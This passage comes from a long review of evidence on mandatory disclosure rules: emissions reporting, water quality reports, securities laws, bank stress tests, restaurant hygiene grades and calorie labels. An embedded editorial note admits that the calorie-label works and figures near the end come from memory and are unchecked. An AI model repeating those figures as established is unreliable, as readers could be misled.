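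Other results fit this explanation. The gap between the highest and lowest emitters within an industry narrowed by 20 to 31 percent, depending on the measure. Facilities whose owners often looked up other companies' financial filings cut emissions by about 7 percentage points more than other facilities did.

Investors hardly seem to have reacted, since share prices of high-emitting and low-emitting companies moved together when the figures came out. Facilities cut emissions about 5 percent more in states whose senators had supported climate legislation, which suggests that managers were worried about future laws. They may have compared their emissions with competitors' partly to avoid standing out if Congress acted.

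Tomar also tested whether measurement alone was enough to reduce emissions. He estimated emissions for earlier years from plants' carbon monoxide, which comes from burning the same fuel, and found no significant cut in 2010 and 2011, when facilities were reporting to EPA but the public could not see the figures. His margin of error allows for a fall of up to about 3 percent, so private reporting may have had a small effect, but probably a smaller one than publication.

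Tomar's comparison covers thousands of plants but only two countries, so anything else that lowered American emissions relative to Canadian ones from 2012 onward would look like an effect of disclosure. Cheap natural gas is an obvious candidate, because fracking had expanded the American supply and gas produces less carbon than oil. Tomar controls for regional gas prices, and the result also holds when he excludes oil and gas facilities. Facilities also certify their own figures, and when Tomar wrote, the EPA had never taken enforcement action under the program.

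### Britain's annual reports

A British rule worked more like the mine-safety rule. Since October 2013, companies incorporated in the UK and listed on major stock exchanges have had to state their total greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports. The European Union carbon market's public register already listed emissions from their large European sites, but readers had to work out which company owned each site and add up the figures.

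*The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance* (Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2021) added up emissions for about five years on either side of the UK's disclosure rule, comparing sites owned by UK-listed companies with sites owned by listed companies elsewhere in Europe. Emissions at the UK companies' sites fell by about 8 percent relative to the others, with no significant change in profit margins. Independent checkers verify the data in the register, so the reported drop is more likely to be real than in most disclosure studies.

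The same British law also required companies to report on wider environmental matters, human rights and the diversity of their staff, so some of the 8 percent might reflect a general push to look responsible rather than the carbon disclosure. The register also covers only European sites, so a company that moved production to Asia would appear to have cut its emissions. Downar and colleagues cite another study that found no sign of companies shifting emissions between countries, but they couldn't check this in their own sample.

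### Emissions that moved to exempt plants

Power plants, which Tomar left out, provide the clearest evidence of leakage. Lavender Yang, Nicholas Muller and Pierre Jinghong Liang studied American power plants from 2004 to 2018. According to NBER's *Emissions Disclosure Requirements Lower CO₂ Output* (2021), a summary of their working paper, plants required to report under the federal program cut their carbon dioxide emission rates by 7 percent. But rates rose by 25 to 56 percent at plants below the 25,000-ton threshold, and companies that owned both kinds of plant appeared to have shifted production to the exempt ones.

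A rise of 25 percent sounds much worse than a fall of 7 percent, but its importance depends on how much the exempt plants emit. Suppose total emissions changed by the same percentages as the rates, and that exempt plants started with a share *s* of all emissions. The two changes cancel out when

7 × (1 − *s*) = 25 × *s*, so *s* = 7/32 ≈ 22 percent.

If emissions at exempt plants rose by 56 percent instead, a share of about 11 percent would be enough.

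The exempt share is probably well below either figure. The program's roughly 6,200 facilities emitted an average of about 500,000 tons each in 2010, twenty times the threshold. If reporting power plants emitted that much on average, it would take about six exempt plants just below the threshold for every reporting plant to bring the exempt share to 22 percent. If the exempt share were 5 percent, a 25 percent rise at those plants would still leave a net fall of 5.4 percent. This calculation is only illustrative, because moving production to an exempt plant raises its total emissions by a larger percentage than its emission rate. Still, it suggests that leakage weakened the effect of disclosure on power plants without canceling it.

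Yang and colleagues disagree with Tomar about why emissions fell. They found larger cuts, about 10 percent, at plants owned by publicly traded companies and attributed this to actual or expected pressure from stockholders. Tomar found larger cuts at facilities whose owners were not publicly traded, though he gives that result little weight. Power companies differ from manufacturers in many ways, so both could be right about their own industries.

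We can be more confident that emissions fell than about why. The three studies compare different groups and use different data, but all estimate a reduction of between 7 and 8 percent, so a flaw in any one comparison would not explain the other two results. Their agreement is slightly weaker evidence than it seems, because journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect.

### The American program may be about to end

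In September 2025, EPA proposed to end greenhouse gas reporting permanently for 46 categories of emitters (EPA fact sheet, 2026) and to suspend it until 2034 for most of the remaining category, oil and gas (EPA, 2025). About 8,200 large emitters currently have to report, according to *EPA delays greenhouse gas reporting requirement* (Chemnick, 2026). If EPA adopts the proposal, the 2024 figures will be the last for most of them.

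EPA has not yet adopted the proposal. In February 2026 it postponed the deadline for reporting 2025 emissions without deciding on the rest of the proposal. On October 14 it postponed the deadline again, to March 10, 2027, and two environmental groups sued over the delay eight days later, according to National Law Review's *States Continue to Expand GHG Reporting as EPA Delays Federal Requirements Again*. Companies are still legally required to report, and figures for 2026 are still due on March 31, 2027. Several states are expanding their own programs.

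Repeal would in principle be a good test of whether disclosure was holding emissions down, but it would also remove the data researchers would need, except in industries such as power generation that report elsewhere.

### Water bills and quality reports

The largest effects were in drinking water, although most of the utilities that had to disclose are not ordinary companies. In 1996 Congress required utilities that supply communities year-round to give their customers an annual report on water quality, including any violations of federal standards. The first reports covered 1998. Utilities serving up to 500 people only had to provide the report on request. Those serving 501 to 9,999 had to publish it, for example in a local newspaper. Larger ones had to mail it to customers, and those serving at least 100,000 also had to put it online.

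Bennear and Olmstead (2008), in *The impacts of the "right to know"*, followed 517 Massachusetts water utilities from 1990 to 2003. The disclosure rule led utilities large enough to be required to mail their reports to cut total violations by 30 to 44 percent and more serious health violations by 40 to 57 percent. But the study covered only one state and had too few utilities of each size to separate the effect of having to mail a report from the effect of having to produce one.

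Baker, Bennear and Olmstead (2022), in *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States*, repeated the analysis with more than 46,000 utilities across the country. They matched utilities above each size threshold with similar ones below it and compared how their violations changed. Disclosure reduced health violations by about 33 percent, and the improvement lasted for at least the four years observed. Mailing the reports or putting them online had no consistent additional effect. The smallest utilities were the least affected by the law, but even they had to report on request, so the study can't fully measure what would have happened without it.

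Baker and colleagues doubt that customers forced the improvement. A water utility is a local monopoly, and even a family that switches to bottled water still needs the tap for showers and laundry. By their estimate, a household drinks only about 3 percent of the water it buys. Political pressure is possible, but utilities responded about equally whatever their customers' income, race or politics. They think the most likely explanation is that utilities learned something about their own operations by preparing the reports, but they have no data on those operations to test this. The explanation fits poorly with Tomar's finding that measurement alone did little to reduce greenhouse gas emissions, unless utilities took the measurements more seriously because customers would see them.

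The violation records are also incomplete. Federal auditors estimated that states correctly reported 76 percent of health violations to EPA, but only about 16 percent of violations of monitoring and reporting rules. These gaps don't bias the result if states missed the same share at large and small utilities before and after 1998, but they do if utilities that now had to publish their violations became better at keeping them out of the records.

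Utilities can avoid violations without falsifying anything. Suppose a utility breaks the rules if more than 5 percent of its water samples contain bacteria. If 3 of its 50 samples do, the rate is 6 percent and it has a violation to report. If it then takes ten more samples where it expects the water to be clean, and they are, the rate falls to exactly 5 percent and it has no violation, even though the water hasn't changed. Earlier research found that utilities sampled strategically to avoid violations, but the national study could not test for this because the sampling records were on paper in thousands of separate files.

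Utilities could also have gamed disclosure by adding more disinfectant, which kills bacteria but creates by-products that may cause cancer. This could reduce the bacterial violations that frighten customers most while increasing by-product violations that few understand. Baker and colleagues found no evidence of this. The fall in violations was therefore probably real in part, but 33 percent is best read as an estimate of how much recorded violations fell, not of how much safer the water became.

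### A randomized trial in Chinese cities

None of these studies chose at random who had to disclose. *Transparency by Chinese cities reduces pollution violations and improves air quality* (Liu, Buntaine and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized experiment with 50 city governments in China. National rules already required cities to publish information about pollution, inspections and complaints, but many published only part of it. The Institute of Public and Environmental Affairs, a Chinese environmental group, rates cities on how much of this information they release. Working with the group, the researchers paired similar cities and chose one from each pair at random. The group published the ratings of the 25 chosen cities and kept those of the other 25 secret.

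The ratings measured only how open a city was, so a badly polluted city could score well. In the first year, publication raised the chosen cities' scores by about seven points out of 100. Over the following years, heavily polluting companies in those cities had 37 percent fewer days in violation of emission limits than similar companies in the other cities. Local governments carried out about 90 percent more inspections, and air pollution fell by 8 to 10 percent relative to the other cities. The pollution figures came from the national network of monitoring stations, so they don't depend on companies' own reports.

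This is the best-designed study of the group, but governments did the disclosing, and the trial placed no new duty on companies. The companies most likely polluted less because officials inspected them more, which fits the American evidence on freedom-of-information laws. The trial is much weaker evidence of what happens when a company has to publish facts about itself and no inspector follows up.

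The seven-point gain in openness also seems too small to have led to 90 percent more inspections only because people read the newly released documents. Officials may have worked harder mainly because someone had started rating them in public. The researchers also chose cities because they seemed likely to respond to a rating, so the effect would probably be smaller in an average city. They note that the result may apply only where the public or higher levels of government want to hold local officials to account.

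## Did mandatory financial disclosure improve securities markets?

Most of the effect in the Chinese trial seems to have come through local officials. Financial disclosure is a favorable case for testing whether investors can produce such an effect instead. If mandated disclosure doesn't help shareholders, it is unlikely to help the neighbors of a chemical plant much. Yet economists spent decades arguing over whether the American securities laws had helped investors at all.

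Congress passed two disclosure laws after the stock market crash of 1929. The Securities Act of 1933 requires a company that offers new shares or bonds to the public to register the sale and give buyers a prospectus that describes its business, finances and plans for the money. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 covers shares that are already trading. It created the SEC and required companies listed on stock exchanges to register, file regular reports with audited accounts, inform shareholders properly before they vote, and report what insiders own and trade. Sommer (1973), then an SEC commissioner, noted in his speech *Required Disclosure in the Stock Market* that Congress had rejected having federal officials judge whether each offering was fair or worth buying.

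Disclosure might keep buyers from overpaying for bad shares and might reduce fraud. Investors who trust the figures might accept a lower return, which would make capital cheaper for companies. Trading might also increase, because buyers would have less reason to fear that the seller knows something they don't.

Higher returns are a poor test of whether a disclosure law worked, because share prices adjust. Suppose a company earns $10 a share each year, insiders take $2 of it, and investors want a return of 10 percent. They will pay $80 for a share that brings them $8. If a disclosure law stops insiders from taking the $2, the share brings in $10 and its price rises to $100. Existing shareholders gain 25 percent once, but anyone who buys afterwards still earns 10 percent. A researcher who compared returns long before the law with returns long after it would find no change.

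### The argument over the first acts

Stigler (1964), in *Public Regulation of the Securities Markets*, made roughly that comparison. He took large new issues of industrial shares from 1923–28 and from 1949–55 and followed their prices for five years, relative to the market. If a new share rose by 50 percent while the market doubled, it scored 150 ÷ 200, or 75 on a scale where 100 means keeping up. His original results for common stocks were:

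| Years after issue | Average, 1923–28 | Average, 1949–55 | Standard deviation, 1923–28 | Standard deviation, 1949–55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81.9 | 81.6 | 43.7 | 23.9 |
| 2 | 65.1 | 73.3 | 46.7 | 27.7 |
| 3 | 56.2 | 72.6 | 43.7 | 31.0 |
| 4 | 52.8 | 71.9 | 48.5 | 30.9 |
| 5 | 58.5 | 69.6 | 65.1 | 38.9 |

In both periods, new shares lost almost a fifth of their value relative to the market in the first year. The later issues did better after that, but the difference was statistically significant only in the third and fourth years. Stigler attributed this difference to the 1928 issues, which made up a third of the earlier group and had little time to get established before the Depression. He doubted that the SEC had saved buyers of new issues a dollar after the costs of regulation, which he thought could reach 5 percent of an issue's value.

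Stigler later acknowledged that the published figures contained many errors. According to the legal scholar Joel Seligman, two critics, Irwin Friend and Edward Herman, corrected them and found that the later issues had done better in all five years. Stigler's own recalculation put them ahead in four. Some of these differences could still be due to chance. Seligman also objects that Stigler ignored dividends, but counting them would probably shrink the later issues' advantage. Stigler did check a small sample, in which the 1920s shares paid two to three percentage points more a year on their issue price.

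The standard deviations are more interesting than the averages because buyers who know little about new companies will pay too much for some and too little for others. These mistakes partly cancel out in the average but widen the spread of results, which was much narrower after the acts. Stigler suggested that the SEC had simply kept new companies out of the market. In 1923–27, 38 of 53 issues came from companies less than three years old, compared with 6 of 26 in 1949–54. Friend and Herman replied that investors who could see the risks had become less willing to buy risky issues. On their reading, disclosure caused the drop in new companies, although some of those missing may have been good companies that could not afford to register.

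Simon (1989), in *The Effect of the 1933 Securities Act on Investor Information*, tried to separate these explanations by accounting for whether a company had sold shares before and whether a third party had appraised the issue. She found that investors had priced shares sensibly before the law where information was easy to get. Her results, like those of other studies of the 1933 act, generally show a narrower spread of returns afterwards and little change in the average. We would expect this pattern if the law helped buyers tell companies apart, but buyers had already been paying less, on average, for shares they knew little about. The Depression and the war also separate the two periods, so the law may not explain all of the change.

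In 1973 George Benston similarly attacked the 1934 act. Many companies on the New York Stock Exchange had already published accounts voluntarily, but 38 percent had not disclosed their sales. Benston found that the act had not raised the market value of the companies it affected most. He also found that share prices barely responded when companies filed their annual reports.

Sommer answered that investors had usually learned the year's profit weeks before the filing. A company that knows it must soon file an accurate report has good reason to make its press release accurate too, so the filing can be useful even if share prices barely move that day. He also noted that Benston had examined one exchange, one year and one form. Nobody can count the frauds that disclosure prevented, but Sommer gave an example of how it might prevent harm. A lawyer for the underwriters of a bond issue by the Penn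 Central railroad insisted on full disclosure, and the issue was canceled shortly before the company collapsed.

Binz and Graham (2022), in *The Information Content of Corporate Earnings*, avoided the filing-day problem by measuring how far share prices moved, for a given amount of news, in the three days around each earnings announcement. For example, if a company's profits beat expectations by 1 percent of its market value, and its shares rise by 1 percent before the law but 2 percent after it, investors have probably come to treat the profit figure as a better guide to the company's future.

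Stock market reactions to earnings reports strengthened after the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, and more so at companies that had previously kept their sales secret. The change was immediate, but companies began disclosing their sales only gradually, so Binz and Graham think something else in the act mattered more, such as enforcement. The effect was larger in industries and states where the SEC enforced the law more actively. This is good evidence that the act made company accounts more informative. It doesn't show whether the benefit was worth the cost, or whether managers ran their companies differently.

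### The 1964 Amendments

The best evidence comes from a gap in the law that Congress left open for thirty years. Many companies traded over the counter, meaning through dealers rather than on an exchange. Those that had made a large public offering since 1936 had two of the four duties, registration and regular reports. The rest had none, regardless of size. In 1962 the SEC surveyed over-the-counter companies and found that more than a quarter had issued no financial report that year. When the surveyed companies asked shareholders to vote on directors, 95 percent of the notices didn't report managers' pay.

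The Securities Acts Amendments of 1964 extended all four duties to over-the-counter companies with at least $1 million in assets and 750 shareholders, and lowered the shareholder threshold to 500 two years later. *Mandated Disclosure, Stock Returns, and the 1964 Securities Acts Amendments* (Greenstone, Oyer and Vissing-Jorgensen, 2005) uses four years of weekly prices for 1,196 over-the-counter stocks, reconstructed from old issues of the financial newspaper *Barron's*. The main group was 240 companies that newly faced all four duties. Another 738 newly faced only the rules on votes and insiders. The paper compares both groups with similar companies on the New York and American exchanges, whose duties had not changed.

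Shares rose by about 3.5 percent more than expected over the ten weeks in which investors learned that a company had begun to comply, and showed no unusual movement in the weeks just before or after. Companies complied on different dates because their financial years ended at different times. This avoids the problem with the toxic-release studies, in which every company's news arrived on the same day.

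Investors would have begun to react earlier, when it became clear that Congress might pass the law, so Greenstone and colleagues also measured returns from January 1963 to November 1965. The companies with four new duties gained between 11.5 and 22.1 percent relative to the listed companies. The range reflects different ways of weighting and matching the companies and adjusting for risk.

Most of these estimates use a four-factor adjustment. Shares tend to rise and fall with the whole market. Small companies' shares also often move together, as do shares that are cheap relative to the company's accounts and shares that have recently done well. The researchers estimated how strongly each group of companies followed these four patterns and subtracted the returns the patterns would predict, leaving the abnormal return.

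The adjustment makes a large difference. In a shorter version for the magazine *Regulation*, Greenstone, Oyer and Vissing-Jørgensen (2006) give the unadjusted gain as 0.053 percent a week. Over 149 weeks that comes to

0.053 × 149 ≈ 7.9 percent,

which could easily be due to chance. Two of the five adjusted estimates also miss the usual 5 percent standard for significance. The long-period result therefore depends on whether the four factors describe these companies' risks correctly. The 3.5 percent result does not, because it appears with or without the adjustment. A reassuring check is that the affected companies showed no significant abnormal returns over the following 58 weeks, when there was little further news about the law.

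### Did managers behave differently?

Greenstone and colleagues think the law made managers focus more on shareholders' interests, but they note that some of the gain may be a transfer from insiders. If disclosure stops a manager from overpaying himself by $1 million, shareholders gain $1 million and he loses the same amount. If it stops him from spending $1 million on a lavish office that he values at only $300,000, shareholders gain $1 million and he loses $300,000, for a net gain of $700,000. Share prices don't show which of these happened, but the manager's conduct changes in both cases.

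Share prices could also have risen without any change in conduct. In a reply to Greenstone and colleagues, the law professor Edmund Kitch suggested that published accounts might make shares easier to analyze, so that buyers will pay more for them. He noted that the companies that faced just the rules on votes and insiders had estimated gains of only 1.9 to 8.4 percent, none of them statistically significant. Those rules are aimed most directly at self-dealing, so they should have mattered more if self-dealing was the main problem.

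Greenstone and colleagues answered that the companies' business results had improved too. From 1962 to 1966, profits at companies with four new duties grew 35 to 44 percent more than at listed companies, and their sales grew about twice as much. But the period starts before the bill existed and ends about a year after most companies had to comply, and it is hard to believe that publishing accounts could double sales growth so quickly. These companies may have been growing faster for other reasons, and if so, some of the 11.5 to 22.1 percent has nothing to do with disclosure either. The 3.5 percent is more reliable, though part of it might reflect accounts that turned out better than investors had feared.

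The study also helps explain why unraveling can fail. Before 1964, companies could have accepted the same duties by listing on an exchange. Of 1,033 over-the-counter companies with known market values, 532 were larger than the smallest quarter of listed companies, so many could probably have listed. The managers who waited for a law may have had reason to, even if disclosure raised share prices. The theory assumes that whoever decides to disclose also benefits from the higher price, but a manager who is taking money out of the company may lose more from disclosure than he gains on his own shares, and scattered shareholders find it hard to overrule him.

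### Companies that left, and laws that nobody enforced

Supporters of the 1964 bill estimated that it would cost most companies only $1,500 to $3,000 a year, but the bill exempted the smallest ones. In 1999 American regulators extended reporting to more small companies by requiring any company quoted on the OTC Bulletin Board, an electronic market for small stocks, to file with the SEC or leave. The cost fell mainly on smaller companies. Brian Bushee and Christian Leuz found in a 2005 study that most of the companies that had not been filing left, generally for a market with looser rules.

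Shares in the companies that stayed and began to file became easier to trade. Shares in companies that had been filing all along also became easier to trade, and their prices rose, although those companies' duties had not changed. Investors may have trusted the whole market more once the companies that did not file had gone. But shareholders in the companies that left still owned their shares, which now traded in a less transparent market. A study of only the remaining companies would miss this leakage. Some of the companies that left were probably hiding something, while others may have been honest businesses that could not justify the expense of filing. It is hard to tell how many there were of each kind, and therefore whether the rule did more good than harm.

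The benefits also depend on enforcement, as they did in 1934. Hans Christensen, Luzi Hail and Leuz studied two European Union directives, one against market abuse and one on transparency. Member states put the directives into force at different times, so the researchers could compare countries with and without them. Shares became easier to trade after adoption, but the improvement was larger in countries that implemented the directives strictly and already had a tradition of strict regulation. The directives therefore did not help countries with weak regulators catch up.

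### Publishing executives' pay

The 1934 act also made listed companies publish what they paid their top executives. Many supporters hoped embarrassment would bring high salaries down. Alexandre Mas studied pay before and after publication and found that disclosure did not lower chief executives' pay on average. If anything, their pay rose relative to that of other very high earners.

One explanation is that executives read the figures too. Suppose three chief executives earn $40,000, $60,000 and $80,000. After publication, criticism brings the highest salary down to $75,000, but the other two use the figures to negotiate raises to $55,000 and $65,000. Pay is now more equal, yet the average has risen from $60,000 to $65,000.

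Comparison with competitors seems to have had a better effect on greenhouse gas emissions, where the highest emitters made the largest cuts, than on executive pay. A chief executive who learns that a competitor earns more has reason to demand the same pay, but a plant manager has little reason to want to match a competitor's higher emissions. Whether publishing a comparison helps therefore depends partly on what the people being compared want.

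### Bank stress tests

Bank stress tests cover a few very large companies, and mostly experts read the results. Supervisors estimate how much each bank would lose in a severe recession and whether it would still have enough capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses. In 2009, during the financial crisis, American supervisors tested the 19 largest bank holding companies and published each one's results, including estimated losses by type of loan. The estimated losses totaled about $600 billion over two years. Supervisors told ten of the companies to raise a total of about $75 billion in capital.

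Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found in 2010 that investors had largely worked out which banks the stress test would find short of capital, but not by how much. Shares fell at banks whose shortfalls were larger than expected. A 2017 study by Mark Flannery, Beverly Hirtle and Anna Kovner found that when supervisors published later results, the tested banks' shares moved more than usual and traded more heavily. Even expert readers therefore learned something from the results. Other researchers have found that a bank's results became fairly predictable from those of earlier years, so these readers may learn less over time.

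It is harder to show that publication changed how banks behaved. Ten banks had to raise capital because supervisors ordered it, and the Treasury promised to provide whatever they could not raise from investors. That promise also made it safer to publish bad news. In July 2010, European supervisors published test results showing that the two largest Irish banks had passed. By November, Ireland needed an international rescue, largely because of its banks, and the tests lost much of their credibility.

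Economists also disagree about how much supervisors should publish about banks' stress test results. Itay Goldstein and Haresh Sapra warned in 2014 that banks might choose their investments to pass the test rather than to reduce risk. Bad results could also frighten a bank's lenders into withdrawing their money at once. And if traders rely on the published results, they may do less research of their own, so supervisors would learn less from market prices.

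The big American banks had published audited accounts for years before the 2009 stress tests, and professional investors had read them closely. Those investors still learned something from the tests, probably because supervisors used confidential records to estimate how each bank would fare in the same hypothetical recession, which investors could not have done from the accounts alone.

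## Did hygiene grades and calorie counts change what restaurants serve?

Bank investors employ analysts to read disclosures, but someone choosing a place for lunch has only a few seconds, so a letter in the window or a number on the menu suits them. Los Angeles County's hygiene grades became the best-known success of this approach, mainly because a study found that they had cut hospital admissions for foodborne illness by 20 percent, but that finding has not held up. Calorie counts have barely changed what people order, though some food labels have led companies to change their recipes for all customers.

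### The Los Angeles grade cards

Los Angeles inspectors had scored restaurants out of 100 for years, taking off five points for food at the wrong temperature and three for signs of cockroaches. The county did not publish the scores or fine restaurants for violations. It closed a restaurant only for a severe problem, such as an infestation, or after two consecutive scores below 60. In November 1997 a local television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty kitchens. A month later the county voted to put grades in restaurant windows, and the rule took effect in January 1998. Scores of 90 or more earned an A, those in the 80s a B and those in the 70s a C. Restaurants below 70 got a card showing their score.

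Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, combined the inspection records with sales tax data and hospital admissions. The average score rose from about 75 in 1996 to about 90 at the end of 1998, but much of that rise was unrelated to the cards. The county changed its scoring rules twice in the period, and the first change alone added about 8 points. Jin and Leslie attributed 4.4 points to mandatory cards.

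Customers responded too. Before 1998, when customers could not see the scores, a restaurant's revenue did not vary with its score. When restaurants had to display their grades, revenue rose by 5.7 percent at those with an A and by 0.7 percent at those with a B, and fell by 1 percent at those with a C. The average restaurant took in about $260,000 a year, so an A was worth roughly $13,000 a year more than a B.

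Cities in the county could decide whether restaurants had to display their grades. Scores rose by 3.25 points even where display was voluntary. This could partly reflect unraveling, but restaurants may have been preparing for compulsory display, which most of these cities introduced within a year.

The hospital data were the strongest evidence, because inspectors can inflate scores but can't change who is hospitalized. Jin and Leslie compared admissions for foodborne illness in Los Angeles with those in the rest of California, and with admissions for other digestive disorders, such as ulcers, that clean kitchens should not affect. In 1998 foodborne admissions fell by 13 percent in Los Angeles and rose by 3 percent elsewhere in the state. Using their full model, they estimated that mandatory grade cards reduced foodborne admissions by about 20 percent.

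Nearly 30 jurisdictions worldwide have since adopted restaurant grading. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that officials or commentators cited the illness result in 61 percent of the debates that preceded these decisions. Fung and colleagues also relied on the result when they presented restaurant grades as a model for other disclosure laws.

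### A salmonella outbreak and a missing term

Ho and colleagues discovered the problem while designing a randomized trial of restaurant grading in Seattle and the rest of King County. They had assumed the Los Angeles result was correct, but found that hospital admissions for foodborne illness varied so much by chance that even a 20 percent effect would be hard to detect. By Jin and Leslie's count, Los Angeles had only 309 to 431 such admissions a year, so one bad outbreak could shift the total.

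They therefore went back to the California data and extended the hospital records from five years to 26. They also collected the illness reports that doctors and laboratories must file, which cover many more people. Los Angeles had about 1,700 laboratory-confirmed salmonella cases a year in the late 1990s, but only about 213 salmonella hospital admissions.

With the original years, Ho and colleagues got much the same result as Jin and Leslie. The longer records showed what had come before. One of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history had struck the south of the state, and it peaked around 1994, just before the original data began. Investigators traced much of it to a single large egg ranch. Egg producers responded with testing and vaccination, and salmonella fell across the region. Orange County, next to Los Angeles, did not grade its restaurants, but its salmonella rate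 fell just as far:

| Year | Los Angeles, cases per 100,000 people | Orange County, cases per 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| 1995 | 23.6 | 25.5 |
| 1996 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998 | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

Salmonella caused 61 percent of the hospital admissions for foodborne illness in the original study. Northern California had few cases from the Salmonella outbreak, so admissions there did not fall similarly when it ended. Comparing Los Angeles with the whole state therefore made the end of the outbreak look like an effect of the hygiene grades.

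Ho and colleagues checked this with a placebo test, in which a researcher looks for an effect where there cannot be one. They ran the original model as if the other Southern California counties had introduced grades in 1998, though none had. The estimated effect was a 24 to 27 percent drop in admissions for foodborne illness, the same range as for the real grades in Los Angeles.

The model also had a flaw of its own. It assumed that, outside Los Angeles, admissions for foodborne illness and for other digestive disorders had changed at the same rate. In the rest of Southern California, foodborne admissions actually fell by about 19 percent after 1998, while the others rose by about 9 percent. The model used the average for both, a fall of 5 percent. In Los Angeles, foodborne admissions fell by 19 percent and the others rose by 8 percent, so the model's estimate of the effect was roughly

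[−19 − (−5)] − [8 − (−5)] = −27 percent.

If each kind of illness is compared with its own trend, the effect vanishes:

[−19 − (−19)] − [8 − 9] = 1 percent.

The flaw mattered less in the original comparison with all of California, where correcting it shrinks the estimates by somewhat more than a third. Correcting it and also accounting for the outbreak brings the estimate to about zero, with a wide margin of error that includes a fall of up to about 18 percent. The Los Angeles data therefore can't rule out a moderate health benefit, but they aren't good evidence of one.

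Jin and Leslie (2019) stood by their conclusion in their reply to *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*. They agreed that the decline in Los Angeles did not differ significantly from the decline in the rest of Southern California, but suggested that the grades might have made restaurants safer across the whole region.

The outbreak explains the regional drop in illness much better than the Los Angeles grade cards do. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), responding to Jin and Leslie, gave several reasons to doubt that the cards caused it. The region covers 55,000 square miles, and San Diego is 120 miles from Los Angeles. Illness had been falling since 1994, long before the first card went up. Inspectors also needed months to visit more than 20,000 restaurants, so any benefit should have appeared first in Los Angeles and spread slowly, but the model estimates the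 same drop everywhere in the first quarter of 1998.

The Seattle trial went ahead, measuring reported illnesses rather than hospital admissions. Handan-Nader and Ho, citing an unpublished manuscript, report that it had an 85 percent chance of detecting a 20 percent effect and found no evidence of any health benefit. A trial of that size could easily miss a 5 percent effect.

New York City introduced letter grades in 2010, and Firestone and Hedberg (2018), in *Restaurant Inspection Letter Grades and Salmonella Infections, New York, New York, USA*, reported that salmonella infections then fell by 5.3 percent a year relative to the rest of the state. But the comparison has the same weakness as the one in Los Angeles, because infections fell almost as fast in the suburban counties around the city (7.5 percent a year) as in the city itself (8.8 percent). Firestone and Hedberg suggest that commuters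 benefited from cleaner restaurants in the city, but something else may equally have reduced salmonella across the whole area. When it introduced grades, the city also changed its fines and how often it inspected restaurants.

*Displaying Restaurant Inspection Grades Linked to Fewer Foodborne Illness Outbreaks* (Henderson, 2022) describes two later American studies that found fewer outbreaks where health departments post grades at the restaurant. In one of them, a survey, departments that posted results at the door reported 55 percent fewer outbreaks than those that posted them only online. But only 149 of 790 departments replied, and departments that post grades may also be better at other parts of their job.

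### From 89 to 90

Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the results on inspection scores and revenue, so the revenue result is still good evidence that customers use a simple grade when they see it at the door. *Digitizing Disclosure* reports a similar response online. After the review site Yelp began showing San Francisco's hygiene scores, purchase intentions fell by 12 percent at low-scoring restaurants relative to others, and by a further 9 percent when Yelp added a warning. Restaurants with a warning were also less likely to receive a second one.

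The scores are weaker evidence that kitchens got cleaner. The distribution of scores in Los Angeles was smooth before the cards, but afterwards it had a tall spike at 90, the lowest A, and a dip at 89. In *The Case in Support of Restaurant Hygiene Grade Cards*, Jin and Leslie (2005) thought it more likely that inspectors were overlooking a violation to spare a restaurant a B than that restaurants were aiming for exactly 90, since few could predict their score that precisely. Inspectors told Jin and Leslie that restaurants had begun pressuring them much more. The spike doesn't show whether inspectors also became more generous with restaurants that deserved an 85.

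This problem is milder than the gaming that published death rates can encourage in hospitals, but it can get worse over time. *Fudging the Nudge* (Ho, 2012) studied grading in other cities. The Transparency Policy Project summarizes its findings as grade inflation in San Diego and significant inconsistency between inspectors in New York. If nearly every restaurant has an A, customers learn very little from the card.

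A grade can also depend heavily on who does the inspecting. In *Restaurant Inspection Scores and Foodborne Disease*, Jones, Pavlin and colleagues (2004) found that across 167,574 inspections in Tennessee, inspectors' average scores ranged from 69 to 92. In Los Angeles, a 92 would earn an A and a 69 would fall below a C. Some inspectors may have covered dirtier restaurants, so the gap may not be due entirely to how strict each inspector was. More worryingly, restaurants that had outbreaks had not scored lower on average than restaurants that had none.

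Jin and Leslie defended the grades as imperfect but informative. Before the grade cards were introduced, the scores of two randomly chosen Los Angeles restaurants differed by 13.5 points on average, while the scores from two inspections of the same restaurant differed by 8.8. A score is therefore some guide to a restaurant's hygiene, but each grade covers only ten points, so a restaurant could easily change grade between inspections without changing anything in its kitchen.

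Seattle and King County tried to fix these problems when they introduced grades in 2017. Ashwood, Elias and Ho (2021), in *Improving the Reliability of Food Safety Disclosure*, found that inspectors agreed much more about critical violations, the ones most likely to make people ill, than about minor ones. The grading system therefore counts only critical violations and averages up to four inspections. It then ranks each restaurant against others in the same inspector's area, so that a strict inspector does not lower the grades of a whole neighborhood.

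The adjustment ranks restaurants only against others in their area, so it hides the difference if one area's restaurants really are dirtier. A restaurant that improves at the same pace as its neighbors also gets no credit, because its rank stays the same. Still, a customer comparing two places on the same street will learn more from the adjusted grade than from the result of a single inspection by an inspector of unknown strictness.

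### Calories on the menu

Calorie labels, unlike hygiene grades, give customers a number without rating it as good or bad. Congress passed the US labeling rule in 2010 as part of the Affordable Care Act, and the rule took effect in May 2018. Chains with 20 or more outlets must print the calories in each standard item on menus and menu boards. Labels can reduce the calories people eat if customers order differently from the same menu or if chains change the menu.

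[Note: the works and figures given for calorie labels, Chile's warnings and trans fat come from memory and need checking at the source.]

Calorie labels have a small effect on what customers choose. Natasha Clarke and colleagues pooled the experiments in a 2025 Cochrane review. On average, people who saw labels chose about 1.8 percent fewer calories, or 11 calories in a 600-calorie meal. Most of these experiments kept the menu fixed, so they measure only how customers respond.

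Since April 2022, England has required food businesses with at least 250 employees to show calorie labels. Megan Polden and colleagues (2024) surveyed more than 6,500 customers before and after the rule and found no significant fall in the calories they bought or ate. The study had no comparison group, so another change in the same months could have hidden a small effect.

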